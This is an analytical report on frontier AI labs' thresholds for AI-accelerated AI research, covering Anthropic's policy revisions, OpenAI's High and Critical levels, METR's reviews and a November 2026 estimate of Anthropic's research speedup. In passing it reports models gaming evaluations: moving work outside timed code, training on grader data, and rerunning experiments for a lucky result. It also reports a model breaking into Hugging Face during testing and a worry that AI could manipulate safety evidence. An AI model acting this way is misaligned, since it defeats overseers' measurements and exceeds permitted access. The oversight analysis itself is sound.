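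The February 24, 2026 rewrite dropped the entry-level threshold. The closest replacement is a threshold for "high-stakes sabotage opportunities", which depends on how heavily a company relies on its AI and how much access the AI has, rather than on whose job the AI could do. The rewrite kept the acceleration threshold but reworded it to describe AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

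Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. The first is a much higher threshold, since in Greenblatt's formula doubling the overall pace takes a labour speedup of 5.3. If the threshold had been about productivity, the median answer of 4 in Anthropic's March poll would have been well past it. Version 3.1 of the policy, which took effect on April 2, specified the rate at which capabilities improve.

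Anthropic described this as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy's substance, but the baseline also changed. In February it was a historical period, which anyone with good records of past progress could in principle look up. Since April it has been the pace Anthropic would expect if AI contributed little to research, which someone has to estimate.

The two baselines can give quite different results. Suppose a company's computing power and algorithmic efficiency each used to grow 3-fold a year, so effective compute grew 9-fold. The company now buys chips fast enough for its computing power to grow 9-fold a year. Effective compute then grows 27-fold a year without any AI help, which is 1.5 times the old pace on a logarithmic scale. The company is halfway from normal progress to the threshold under the historical baseline, but no closer to it under the April baseline.

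Anthropic did not change the AI research threshold in version 3.2 (April 29) or version 3.3 (May 26). Version 3.3, which mainly revised the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, was still the latest version at the start of July.

### What "double the rate" means

Anthropic defines double the rate of progress as two years' worth of baseline progress in one year. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow 3-fold in a normal year, so effective compute grows 9-fold. The threshold is therefore 9 × 9 = 81-fold growth in one year. Growth of 18-fold would be twice the usual factor, but only about 1.3 times the usual pace.

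If computing power keeps growing 3-fold, reaching the threshold requires a progress multiplier of 3, which is equivalent to a labour speedup of about 7.4 under Greenblatt's formula.

The 3 and 3 are only an example, and other mixtures give different thresholds. In the table, computing power always grows at its baseline rate, and the labour speedup again comes from Greenblatt's formula.

| Baseline growth in computing power | Baseline growth in algorithms | Effective compute at double the rate | Progress multiplier needed | Labour speedup needed |
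|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 9x | 729x | 2.5 | 5.3 |
| 3x | 3x | 81x | 3 | 7.4 |
| 9x | 3x | 729x | 4 | 12 |

In general, the multiplier needed is 1 + 1/*a*, where *a* is the share of baseline progress that comes from algorithms. When a company's computing power grows faster, that share shrinks and its AI has to contribute more before the company reaches the threshold, even though its models are improving faster than before.

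Anthropic also requires it to be plausible that the doubling is substantially due to the automation of research or engineering, rather than to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity. Read strictly, this adds little, because a baseline without AI help already includes the extra staff and chips. But it matters in practice, because estimates of that baseline will probably start from past trends. Suppose capabilities improve 2.2 times as fast as they used to, and would have improved 1.5 times as fast without AI because of extra chips. The pace has more than doubled compared with the past, and AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the change, but the pace is only about 1.5 times (2.2 / 1.5) what it would have been without AI. The April wording points to the comparison without AI, by which the pace is still some way short of doubling.

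Plausibility is a low standard of proof, and Anthropic can declare the threshold crossed as soon as it expects the doubling, without waiting a year to see 81-fold growth. But it doesn't have to publish a forecast, and two people with the same data may well disagree about whether to expect the doubling.

The other way to cross the line is for models to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. If those people cost $200 million a year, AI that could do their work for $1 billion would count. The threshold depends on whether the models could do the work, so Anthropic can't stay below it by keeping a few people at one step of the process, as it could under the definition of full self-improvement in its June essay.

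Anthropic's threshold covers AI research and any other field where very fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics and weapons development. Anthropic currently tests only for AI research, because its models are probably best suited to that work and it is easier to assess. It also expects faster AI progress to bring on the other dangers quickly. It says that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with milder requirements, might be sensible, but it has not set any.

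### What Anthropic has to do after crossing

Crossing the threshold does not by itself require Anthropic to stop. Until it rewrote its policy in 2026, the company promised to hold back its models unless it had adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. It dropped this promise, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

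Anthropic now separates its recommendations for the whole industry from its own commitments. It recommends that any developer past the threshold make a strong argument for three claims. The first is that nobody, including a team backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. The second is that the same holds for insiders, including the company's chief executive. The third is that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own initiative. AI may be doing much of the safety research by then, so Anthropic warns that the AI could have manipulated the evidence for such an argument.

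Anthropic's own plans are more modest. They include ambitious security research, systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, and logs of all critical AI development activity, which AI would search for problems. Anthropic reported in April that it had launched the security projects, without waiting for the speedup threshold to be reached.

Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a model past the threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it instead has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its level of protection matches theirs.

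These two promises leave out the situation that seems most likely in a close race. If Anthropic and a lab with weak safeguards cross the line within a month of each other, Anthropic is not clearly ahead and its competitors are not all safe, so neither promise applies. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the promises don't cover, and under the April version it is explicitly free to pause.

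Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision on each *Risk Report*, the company's public assessment of the dangers of its models. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some board members, only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI is dangerous anyway.

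An outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers a model past the threshold and the public version omits important information. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly complete version and are asked to comment publicly within 30 days. But the review is required only if Anthropic itself has concluded that a model is past the threshold, which is the judgement an outsider would most want to check. Version 3.2 partly fixed this by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review.

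### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. This is close to what Greenblatt calls parallel labour acceleration, since the comparison is to having extra people instead of faster ones. Even if the assistants helped as much as doubling everyone's speed, overall progress would be only about 1.3 times as fast under his formula.

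When a model reaches the High level for self-improvement, OpenAI has to protect it against theft to a set standard. A model at the High level for cybersecurity also needs safeguards against misuse and against its own misbehaviour. OpenAI treats High self-improvement mainly as an early warning, and says by then it needs to have made significant progress on the safety research and security it will want at the Critical level.

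OpenAI classifies a model as Critical if it can carry out fully automated AI research, and gives two indicators of this. The leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator is that the model causes a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains this pace for several months.

Although OpenAI's factor of 5 is only two and a half times Anthropic's factor of 2, the difference in what AI has to contribute is much larger. With Anthropic's example baseline, five times the normal pace is 9^5, or about 59,000-fold growth in effective compute a year. If computing power supplies its usual factor of 3, algorithms have to improve nearly 20,000-fold, which is nine normal years of progress. The progress multiplier is therefore 9, compared with 3 for Anthropic's line. In Greenblatt's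 formula the staff would have to work about 54 times as fast, compared with 7.4. (The comparison is rough, because OpenAI measures from 2024. If computing power now grows faster than it did then, its line is somewhat nearer.)

A lab could go from 1.3 times the normal pace of research to nearly 5 times without reaching a new level in OpenAI's policy. Anthropic's threshold is between these two speeds.

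At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The company had not written that standard when it published the policy, so the condition for ending a halt was still undefined. The internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. A board committee oversees the decision.

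The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had two similar triggers but no numerical threshold for speedup. Its acceleration level applied once people had used AI to speed up AI development and progress had become substantially faster than historical rates. Its automation level applied to AI that could do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. "Substantially" leaves more room for judgement than a factor of 2 or 5, although a number helps only if someone can measure the speedup.

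### Whether OpenAI's line comes too late

In May 2026, a critic of OpenAI's policy argued that the lagging indicator would be triggered only after about three years' worth of progress, and that nobody could measure it. The three-year estimate assumes that "several months" means six, and that the pace goes from normal to five times normal and stays there.

Six months at five times the normal pace is two and a half years of progress. The other half-year presumably comes from the period when the pace is rising. If the pace rose smoothly from 1 to 5 times normal over a year, that period would add another two and a half years, for a total of five. If "several months" means three and the rise is sudden, the total is 15 months. So three years is a fair middle figure, but the wording allows anything from a little over one year to five. By comparison, if Anthropic waited to observe a full year at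 double the rate, it would see two years of progress, and its policy allows it to act earlier.

The critic also thought the leading indicator came too late, since a model that does research better than the best humans is already the thing to worry about. On Kokotajlo and Lifland's numbers, the indicator may not lead by much. They give a superhuman AI researcher a progress multiplier of 25, but the fivefold pace requires a multiplier of only about 9. The pace would therefore reach fivefold before the superhuman researcher arrived, and the leading indicator could be met first only because the lagging one has to last for several months. However, OpenAI does not define a superhuman research scientist and might apply the term to a weaker system.

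OpenAI's strongest defence is that other parts of its policy rely on forecasts. OpenAI requires additional safeguards during development for models it forecasts will reach Critical, and it promises to start work on safeguards when a model looks likely to reach a threshold. If OpenAI makes these forecasts honestly, it can add safeguards without waiting for the lagging indicator, but the mandatory halt still applies only at the Critical level.

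The complaint about measurement is harder to answer because OpenAI does not say what makes an improvement generational or how to tell when two improvements are equivalent. Even its own example, the step from o1 to o3, is ambiguous. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on September 12, 2024, announced o3 on December 20, and released o3 on April 16, 2025. The step took 14 weeks if measured to the announcement and 31 weeks if measured to the release, so a fifth of it is either just under 3 weeks or about 6 weeks. OpenAI gives the faster pace as 4 weeks, which implies a 20-week step. The required speed therefore varies by about a factor of two depending on which dates one picks.

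The critic also suggested that a fivefold acceleration might already be within the error of existing measurements, citing an Epoch AI estimate that algorithms for the main training run double in efficiency every 4.5 to 14.3 months. The estimate doesn't quite support this. Starting from the middle of that range, about 8 months, a fivefold acceleration would cut the doubling time to 1.6 months, well outside the range, while a twofold acceleration would cut it to 4 months, only just outside. Uncertainty of this size is a bigger problem for Anthropic's threshold than for OpenAI's, which is easier to recognize because it comes so late.

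Another objection is that if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI can lower its own requirements in that area. It has to confirm the facts rigorously, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it publicly and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions do constrain OpenAI, but it judges the risk itself, and being more protective than a careless rival may not require much. A lower standard could also shorten a halt, since the halt ends when OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet the standard.

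The critic wanted an independent body to decide when a model crosses the threshold. Outside organisations had tested GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, for biological and cyber risks, but its system card listed no outside evaluator for self-improvement. The critic also proposed replacing the speedup threshold with a rule to halt when AI can complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person two months, roughly the work behind a paper at a leading AI conference. This rule measures what the AI can do instead of how fast research goes, so it needs no baseline for research speed and no attribution of speedups to AI. But someone would have to build and grade a large set of two-month tasks. When somebody in the discussion argued for stopping immediately, the reply was that a future threshold is politically easier to accept.

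### OpenAI's announced rewrite

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because the document, most of which it dated to December 2023, no longer fit the systems the company was building. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that two events prompted the decision: an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing, and another model, Astra, had come close to the Critical level for cybersecurity.

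Astra gives some idea of what a halt at Critical might look like. OpenAI paused work on the model in August, when it suspected that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it was, the first OpenAI model placed at that level, and described the stronger safeguards planned for its release. The process took weeks. The policy has the same halt rule for self-improvement, but one cybersecurity case is weak evidence of how OpenAI would apply the rule there. Blocking users' requests for help with hacking does not slow a model that is speeding up its own developer's research.

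OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten policy by the end of November 2026, so the fivefold speedup threshold from April 2025 would still apply. OpenAI had earlier said in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under European law, that it would keep using and developing the Preparedness Framework for the most serious risks.

OpenAI's other statements since August suggest a different approach. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. The company was working on a framework to codify this. Such a rule would apply whether or not anyone could show that research had sped up.

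OpenAI has also described limits without giving numbers. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes a September blog post in which OpenAI wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening and that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely". Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on November 30 for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

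## Anthropic's judgements of its own twofold threshold, February to September 2026

Whenever Anthropic releases an important model, it has to judge whether the model has crossed the AI research threshold in its policy. In 2026 it published only negative judgements, but the evidence it relied on kept changing, and through the spring it was less confident in each judgement than in the one before.

Anthropic used to rely on testing models with research tasks that take a skilled person hours, such as making a piece of code run faster. A model that failed clearly could not do a researcher's job. By November 2025, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, that model had just about reached the scores at which the tests could no longer rule out that ability. The company therefore also surveyed 18 of its staff who used the model heavily, and none thought it could fully automate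 the job of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic had set a lenient bar for the survey, under which the threshold would count as ruled out if most respondents thought the model couldn't do the job and most put its productivity gain below threefold. Eight of the 18 could therefore have thought the model capable of the job without changing the finding.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the survey of 16 staff

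Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 and passed most of the remaining tests. In one of them, the model has to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on an AI chip. Anthropic equates a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours of expert work. Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold with an experimental scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and organizes its work. This was more than twice its result with the usual scaffold, so the model could do more than the standard test showed.

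The finding therefore relied mainly on another staff survey. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, none of the 16 respondents believed that three months of better scaffolding and tools could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. They thought it had enough "raw power" for the work but handled ambiguous week-long tasks badly and didn't understand the organization's priorities. They estimated that it raised their own productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Anthropic called the case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and thought it very likely that near-future models could cross it.

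The survey was about the entry-level threshold, which Anthropic dropped from its policy less than three weeks later. The company then reused the answers in its *Risk Report* (2026) for February, the first under the new policy, which rated the risk from automated research as "very low" and described Opus 4.6 as far from being able to fully automate the activities that research needs. A model that can't do the most junior job can't do every research job, so the survey would support that description well if its answers were reliable. It is much less relevant to whether AI could double the pace of progress while people still held the senior jobs.

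### METR's review of the February report

The most detailed outside check of this reasoning is METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR saw the survey questions, which Anthropic had not published, and found that the lowest answer to the key question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The result would therefore have been 0 out of 16 even if all 16 people had put the chance at 40%. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%", or letting people write in any percentage.

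Five of the 16 had at first given some other answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR worried that people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form, but it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. Anthropic also went back only to people whose answers implied more risk, so nobody would have found out if some of the other eleven had misread the question in the opposite direction.

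One of the five never directly answered the question again, but Anthropic counted that person as a no. In fact, fifteen people put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up, and one gave no direct answer. METR (2026) treated the miscount as a significant issue in its original review, but dropped the complaint from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. The opening sentence described the survey as one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model needed the next level of safeguards. The key question was in a table whose heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a similar worry from the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who saw a clear potential for groupthink and for professional or social pressure.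 Staff who answer that a model has crossed the threshold create work and delay for their own employer.

METR's most important objection for the twofold threshold is that ruling out full automation does not rule out a large speedup. It gives the example of AI that does all the engineering, runs the experiments and analyses the results, while people only choose the overall direction. If choosing the direction takes a fifth of researchers' time, handing over the rest could make them up to five times as fast. In Greenblatt's formula, that makes overall progress about 1.95 times as fast. The lab could therefore nearly reach Anthropic's threshold with an AI that would not count as a replacement for its researchers.

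METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It thought the report's evidence was inadequate and said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. It relied on its own testing and on the fact that the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating any dangerous field of research. Evidence from public use exists only for models already on the market, so Anthropic would not have it for Mythos Preview, which it kept to a small group of partners.

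The review was also slow compared with the pace of model releases. METR began it on March 6 and published it on May 8, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which the review does not cover. Anthropic made no redactions, but it had the right to veto publication, which METR wants to limit in future reviews.

### How Anthropic measured the bend at Mythos Preview

By April, Mythos Preview had reached the 40-hour standard on two of the three tasks that had one, and Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that the test suite no longer gave evidence that the model was below the threshold. The model had also found two new ways to cheat. In one task it moved the work outside the timed section of the program, and in another it found the data the grader would use and trained on it. Anthropic excluded those runs from the scores.

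Anthropic surveyed staff again, this time asking 18 people. One thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to do so after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with respondents, but it didn't do so this time. The result, five out of 18, is close to the five out of 16 who initially gave worrying answers about Opus 4.6. Since Mythos Preview was clearly the better model, either staff had raised their standards or the question is too coarse to detect a difference of this size.

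Anthropic therefore added a measure of progress itself. It built an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. The index uses a statistical method from exam design that estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so it can place a model that has been run on only some of the benchmarks. The estimate is least reliable for the most capable models, because few of the benchmarks were hard enough for Mythos Preview. When a model gets almost everything right, its score gives little indication of how far its ability exceeds the level the benchmarks test.

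Anthropic then plotted scores over time for the models that had set a company record. It chose a break point, fitted one straight line to the models before it and another to those after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means that scores are rising twice as fast as before. Anthropic did this with the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. With the break at Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4.

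Most of this spread comes from dividing one jump by different lengths of time. Suppose a company's best score normally rises 15 points a year, and its newest model lands 6 points above that trend, roughly as Mythos Preview did. The table shows the slope of a straight line from the break point to the new model.

| Months from the break to the new model | Points gained | Points per year | Slope ratio |
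|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.5 | 51 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 11 | 33 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 13.5 | 27 | 1.8 |
| 12 | 21 | 21 | 1.4 |

For the same model, the company's pace comes out well above or well below twofold, depending on where the analyst starts counting. More models after the break would show which result is right, but none exist yet when a company has to judge a new model.

Anthropic intends the slope mainly to show that models fall below the threshold. It reasons that if capabilities are not improving faster than before, AI can't be speeding them up much. This is a sensible first check, but it can miss a doubling relative to progress without AI. If people working without AI would now make progress half as fast as they used to, AI that doubled their pace would leave the slope unchanged.

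### Why Anthropic did not credit the bend to AI

The measured ratio was at or above 2 for some of the break points, so the finding depended on what had caused the bend. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify and concluded that the AI models of the time had not helped them significantly. It considers this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it can least support in public, because the advances are secret. It gave external reviewers more detail.

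Interviews are a reasonable way to find out who had an idea, but they are much less good at showing how much sooner it came because AI had written and debugged the code for the experiments leading up to it. If the speedup that heavy users of Opus 4.5 reported in November was even roughly right, some of the time saved probably went into developing Mythos Preview, even if a person had every important idea.

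Anthropic also argued that the slope up to Mythos Preview reflects the work that went into building it, and that any AI help with that work came from earlier models. So even if AI had caused the bend, Anthropic wrote, "the model it would implicate is not the one we are assessing". Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, called this a minor to moderate issue with the assessment. He thought the argument was backward, because if weaker models had sped up progress a lot, a stronger one should speed it up more. Good's intelligence explosion depends on the same relation. Anthropic is right that any help would have come from earlier models, but if that help had caused a twofold bend, an earlier model would already have crossed the threshold, and Anthropic would have cleared it at the time.

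The company also argued that the fourfold productivity gain its staff reported falls short of doubling overall progress, as it does in Greenblatt's formula.

Finally, Anthropic had investigated early claims inside the company that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. The contributions were real but smaller than first thought. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified, and in others credit became harder to assign once Anthropic had pieced together the full timeline. This is useful evidence and a good reason to distrust first impressions, but Anthropic acknowledges a selection bias because it followed up positive claims. If AI mostly helps through thousands of small savings that nobody thinks worth announcing, an investigation of announced breakthroughs would miss that help.

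In reaching its verdict, Anthropic gave most weight to its own daily use of Mythos Preview, which did not seem close to replacing its researchers, especially the senior ones. The Responsible Scaling Officer made this judgement from conversations with staff and from watching how research was going. Anthropic published examples of the model's failures to illustrate it. In one session, a user caught four errors in a tutorial and kept finding mistakes after asking twice for a fact-check. In another, the model gave two confident and contradictory explanations of how Anthropic's own programming interface works, and a single test call then showed that the interface accepted what the model had just said was impossible. After one optimization task, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating identical code to get a favorable measurement by chance.

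The failures are convincing evidence that Mythos Preview was not a senior researcher, but Anthropic needs another premise to draw a conclusion about the pace of progress. It argues that, because so much talent and computing power already go into AI, doubling the pace would take either AI broad enough to replace many senior staff or extreme specialized skill that everyone would notice. METR's example of an AI that does everything except choose the direction doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it would leave the senior staff in place and still nearly double the pace.

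An external partner tested Mythos Preview on an unpublished machine-learning problem whose solution involved five key insights. Mythos Preview found four of them, while Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to find and implement those four. Mythos Preview missed the fifth partly because it judged its own ideas poorly and partly because it ran out of time. The testers warned that the problem was unusually well suited to AI because the model could check its results quickly.

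Anthropic concluded, with "less confidence than for any prior model", that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold. In November it had said only that ruling out its thresholds was becoming increasingly difficult. Anthropic had now reached the same conclusion for three models in a row, with less confidence each time. The policy does not specify how confident the company must be to conclude that a model has not crossed the threshold.

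### The later models and the August Risk Report

Claude Opus 4.7 followed nine days after Mythos Preview and appeared to return to the earlier trend. Anthropic put it 1 point above the trend line through its models up to Opus 4.6, which is within the usual error. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the same line, or about five months ahead of it. This is consistent with Mythos Preview being a one-off jump, perhaps because it was a bigger model. But Mythos Preview was too new to have helped much with Opus 4.7, so the result is weak evidence about whether Mythos Preview would speed up later work.

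It takes a long time to tell a one-off jump from a lasting doubling. If the company in the table gains 6 extra points once and then goes back to 15 points a year, about five months after the break it will be level with a company whose pace has permanently doubled. After eight months the two will be only 4 points apart, and Anthropic described the error bars on Mythos Preview's score as quite large. By the time the difference is clear, the company that doubled its pace will have been working at that speed for most of a year.

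Opus 4.7 did not affect the slope ratio, because Anthropic counts only models that set a new record. The next Opus model, Claude Opus 4.8, was also below the record. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, dated May 28, concludes overall that the model does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, similarly concludes that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, the company's strongest model on general release.

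Comparing a new model with one that has already passed saves a lot of work. It is also sound for dangerous abilities, since a weaker model shouldn't be able to do anything important that a stronger one can't. But the pace of research can rise without a stronger model, because staff learn to delegate more, the company runs more copies, or somebody builds a better scaffold, as the kernel test with Opus 4.6 showed. Better models surely explain part of the rise in Claude's share of Anthropic's research between February and August, and new habits explain another part. A check that starts with whether the latest model is the strongest so far would miss the part due to new habits.

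The Risk Reports could fill this gap, since they cover the company's activities as a whole and come out every three to six months. The August 2026 report again treated automated AI research as a separate danger. It considered both the risk Anthropic adds to what other developers are doing and the risk if every developer behaved as Anthropic does. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, complains that at several points Anthropic in effect concedes his objections and then leaves its conclusions unchanged. He also notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review of the report, and thinks it should at least do so next time. METR's review of the February report had found problems that readers could not have spotted in the published version.

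Anthropic became less certain that summer about what the models might do. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 refers to the August report for Anthropic's "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. This uncertainty has no direct bearing on how fast the models are speeding up research.

Anthropic does not appear to have declared the twofold threshold crossed by the end of September. Outsiders could not check this with the company's own method, because most of the benchmarks and the interviews used to assign credit are private. METR had to use other evidence when it estimated Anthropic's pace in November.

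## METR's outside estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, November 2026

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, a small team from METR studied Anthropic's internal records to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. It judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was responsible for most of the increase. Whether this meets the similar-sounding threshold in Anthropic's policy depends on the baseline, which Anthropic has changed more than once.

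METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe, but Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

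*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) gives METR's list of what it saw. The list includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, headcounts, records crediting advances to particular people, and Anthropic's spending on running AI agents. METR also saw how efficiently Anthropic had used chips and data over the years. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive and kept some topics out of the interviews.

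METR estimated Anthropic's acceleration at 1.9, while Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put it at 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR explained that its figure was higher because it included new, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October.

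### The slope since October 2025

The 1.9 figure comes from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The confidence interval doesn't account for uncertainty about METR's method of analysis. When METR varied the analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and with models from all developers included it was 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, in which case part of the acceleration isn't real, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence besides the index, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

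Anthropic's April analysis gives some reason to trust the slope. With the break at Opus 4.5, Anthropic found scores rising 28.8 points a year, 1.86 times the earlier rate. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, reads METR's new trend line as 29 points a year. So the slope has hardly changed after half a year of further models, although Anthropic may have changed the benchmarks in the index in the meantime. This is evidence against Mythos Preview being only a one-off jump, because such a jump on top of the old trend would give a total rise of about 21 points in a year.

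A jump combined with a smaller acceleration is harder to rule out. dprkay had Claude redraw METR's chart in several ways and found that the points also fit quite well with a jump at the Mythos models followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. dprkay objects that METR's trend lines push readers towards one interpretation of a few points, when METR was allowed to publish so little other data. If the mixed version is right, Anthropic's continuing pace is closer to 1.6 times the earlier pace than to twice it, and part of the year's gain won't recur.

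### Computing power, hiring and data

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Growth at the usual rate can't explain it, because the baseline already includes that growth. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each 1% increase in training compute adds 0.065 index points, so tripling compute adds only about 7 points. If Anthropic's index behaves similarly, training compute would have to grow about 26-fold a year, instead of threefold, to raise the slope from 15 to 29 points a year by itself. METR would almost certainly have noticed that in the training records.

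Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and METR's statement doesn't cover it. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports how much Anthropic spent in the third quarter on computing power it had not contracted for long in advance. If a good part of that computing power went to experiments, research would have sped up even without help from AI. Under Greenblatt's formula, if researchers had twice the computing power that the usual growth would have given them, algorithmic progress would be 1.37 times as fast and overall progress about 1.24 times as fast. That alone would slightly exceed the speedup that METR's central figures leave for all causes other than AI.

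Hiring is a less likely cause. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and has not seen the unredacted version. She argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic's human workforce is still growing at about its old rate. She also doubts that hiring any number of people could have sped up Anthropic's research this much.

Data's contribution is the hardest for the public to judge. METR saw how Anthropic's data efficiency had changed and found no sign that a shortage of data would hold the company back over the next 12 months. But METR published no separate figures for the stages of training, so outsiders cannot tell whether better data accounts for some of the gain.

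### One breakthrough, arriving late

A single change in method could also have caused the acceleration. In late 2024, AI companies began using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to reason step by step before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI progress and checked how well each predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models.

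The blogger nostalgebraist applied this to Anthropic in a comment on METR's report, posted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running thread. The industry's best ECI score began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, which nostalgebraist attributes to OpenAI's models alone. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because agents were not good enough at the time. nostalgebraist therefore asks why Anthropic's acceleration shouldn't be the same speedup from reasoning training, a year later.

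METR partly agrees. It thinks causes other than AI help probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and that AI's contribution has grown since. The disagreement is about what keeps the pace high now. One argument for METR's view is that a breakthrough's benefits should fade as researchers use up the easy improvements it makes possible, so something else must be sustaining the pace a year later. But according to nostalgebraist, OpenAI's pace stayed roughly constant after its own acceleration. If a new training method could keep OpenAI at a doubled pace for a year or so, it could do the same for Anthropic.

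The comparison with OpenAI shows that the timing and shape of the curve aren't enough to establish the cause. AI help may still be important at Anthropic, where staff now delegate far more work than anyone did in 2024, but establishing the cause requires knowing where the individual improvements came from. METR had records of this, which is the best reason to take its attribution seriously, but its reasons for the attribution are redacted.

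### How METR arrived at 80%

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, a figure it calls substantially uncertain. Staff said AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". Ball calls this weak recursion.

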